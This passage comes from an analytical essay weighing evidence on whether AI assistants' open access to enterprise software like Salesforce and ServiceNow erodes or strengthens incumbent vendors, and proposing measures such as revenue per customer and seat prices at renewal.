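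Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called customers' seats "durable" and said that the company had lengthened contracts of every type. The contract figures offer only modest support. 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026) gives total contracted revenue as $65.3 billion, up 10%. Longer contracts should increase the part due after 12 months, but that part was $31.7 billion, only about 5% more than a year earlier. Benioff could still be right, since older contracts run down until customers renew them, but a count of seats would be stronger evidence.

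ServiceNow's operating margin suffered mainly from acquisition costs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). Its renewal rate was 98%, compared with 97% a year earlier, or 98% excluding one large federal agency that had closed, according to Webull's *ServiceNow (NOW) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. These renewal rates are strong evidence that customers are not rushing to leave.

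A steady renewal rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The rate normally measures departures, so a customer that stays but drops 30% of its seats may still count as renewed. It also reacts slowly, because if every customer signs for three years, only about a third can leave in any one year, and most of those now renewing chose the product before it had a connector.

Revenue from AI doesn't isolate the effect of open access either. Henriques reports that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce rose from $100 million to $1.5 billion within a year and a half of its launch. That revenue comes from Salesforce's own assistants rather than from access by Claude or ChatGPT, and it equals only about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year. According to Jadeja (2026), in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders*, Salesforce has now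 stopped reporting the figure, so outsiders have lost one of the few numbers they could track each quarter.

### How much assistants use the software

Honeycomb says that assistants make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries, so they are already substantial users of at least one product. But the percentage doesn't show whether assistants' queries add to people's or replace them. Suppose people used to make 100 queries. If they still make 100 and assistants add 25, assistants make 20% of a larger total. If people now make 80 and assistants make 20, the share is also 20%, but the total is still 100.

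The difference matters much more to a vendor that charges by seat than to one that charges by the volume of data it stores, because people who make fewer queries may eventually give up their seats. Honeycomb's users are also mostly engineers, who took up AI assistants early, so a payroll vendor shouldn't expect the same share.

ServiceNow has a more direct measure of outside access. Its Action Fabric product opens its workflows to outside assistants and runs the new ChatGPT plugin. Customers' use of Action Fabric rose 500% from the second quarter to the third, according to 金融界. ServiceNow announced the product only in May, so second-quarter use was probably very low. The increase shows interest, but it doesn't show how much customers paid or whether the same customers bought fewer seats.

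Salesforce says its AI agents and features carried out 7.2 billion tasks in its latest quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) notes that Salesforce restated the earlier number under a new measure. A task can be trivial or valuable, and the count doesn't separate Salesforce's own assistants from outside ones. Both sides of the argument predict that such numbers will rise, so an increase is little evidence for either.

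### Evidence that customers have replaced a product

A documented case of a customer leaving would be more informative than any of these totals. VentureBeat mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that some companies are trying to use AI to build complete replacements for their customer databases. These attempts prove little, because many could look successful for the first month, and the company still has to move its records, rebuild its permissions and fix the software after the employee who built it leaves.

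Some examples support McDermott's claim that customers are replacing older databases, though they come from a rival. The financial technology company Jack Henry chose ServiceNow's customer software, and Germany's professional football league moved its fan service from seven digital channels to one ServiceNow platform within a month. Both customers chose another established vendor. Neither example shows that an open connector made leaving easier, or that the customer put an assistant on top of cheap storage.

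An established vendor would still be hurt if another one replaced it. Assistants might shift business among established vendors without shrinking the whole group, a third possibility that is often missing from both arguments.

To count as good evidence, a case would need to name the old and new products, give the full cost of moving and the reason for leaving, and report whether the replacement still worked a year later. Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told Jose that the feared disruption hadn't happened "anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street expected, which leaves open the possibility that it will come later.

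### Vendors in different positions

A system of record has the strongest protection. The leasing firm's invoices depend on its customer database, as do other programs that copy data from it, so an assistant can replace the screens without replacing the database behind them. The vendor's main danger is having to accept a lower price or fewer seats because people no longer value the screens. A vendor whose product holds complicated rules has more protection than one whose product is mostly a list of contacts.

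A thin workflow tool is in a much worse position. Suppose the leasing firm also pays for an add-on that finds upcoming renewals and reminds the sales staff. The add-on keeps few records of its own, and the assistant can now do the same job with two searches and three new tasks. Opening the add-on to assistants wouldn't help its vendor much, because the assistant can query the database directly. The add-on's best defence is its reliability, since a fixed program never miscounts the companies. It also costs very little to run every night.

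A data supplier, such as a company that sells credit ratings, has less reason to care which screen the answer appears on. Assistants could be good for its business, because a person might check the credit of one doubtful buyer, while an assistant can easily check all 14. But if several suppliers sell the same ratings, an assistant can compare their prices on every request. The supplier also loses repeat sales if the customer or the assistant's maker stores the answers. It is in a good position if nobody else has the data and its contracts limit reuse, and in a poor one otherwise.

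Companies that sell security or monitoring may gain the most, because every new assistant is another thing to monitor. ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, made this argument about her company's products. Share prices loosely fit it. Between the end of June and early October, the median gain was 58% for security companies, 40% for makers of general business applications and 36% for makers of industry-specific software, according to 中财网. But those groups don't separate systems of record from thin tools, and security companies also benefited from a wider rise in security spending.

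One company can hold several of these positions. Salesforce has a customer database that serves as a system of record, a chat product called Slack, and its own Agentforce assistants, which compete with the outside assistants it allows to connect. A customer could move its daily work to ChatGPT and stop paying for Agentforce while becoming more dependent on the database.

### Measures that would tell the arguments apart

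The most useful measures are those for which the two sides predict different results.

| Measure | If incumbents lose | If incumbents gain |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue per customer after it connects an assistant | Falls, because usage fees don't make up for lost seats | Rises, because usage adds more than the seats lose |
| Price per seat at renewal, after discounts | Falls, even among customers who stay | Holds steady |
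| Full cost of moving to another vendor | Falls year by year | Stays high, mostly because of rules and permissions |
| How often customers change assistants | Rarely, because one assistant holds their skills and habits | Often, without disturbing the system of record |
| Where developers publish new tools | Mainly in the assistants' directories | Mainly on the vendors' platforms |

The first two are the most important, and vendors already have the data. To isolate the effect of open access, a vendor should compare customers who connected an outside assistant with similar customers who didn't. Suppose the first group goes from an average of 100 seats to 90 and the second from 100 to 94. Something that affects both groups, such as job cuts, probably explains six of the ten seats the first group lost. The connector might explain the other four.

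Even this comparison can mislead, because customers who connect an assistant early may differ from the rest. They may, for example, have already been planning to cut staff. A better comparison group would be customers who wanted to connect but couldn't for a technical reason, such as an identity provider that doesn't support their assistant's way of registering. One example is the Claude and ChatGPT users who couldn't connect to Microsoft's Azure DevOps server.

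Long contracts will delay evidence of the effect on established software companies. A customer that signed a three-year contract in March 2026, the month before Salesforce's hosted servers came out of beta, won't negotiate its next one until early 2029.
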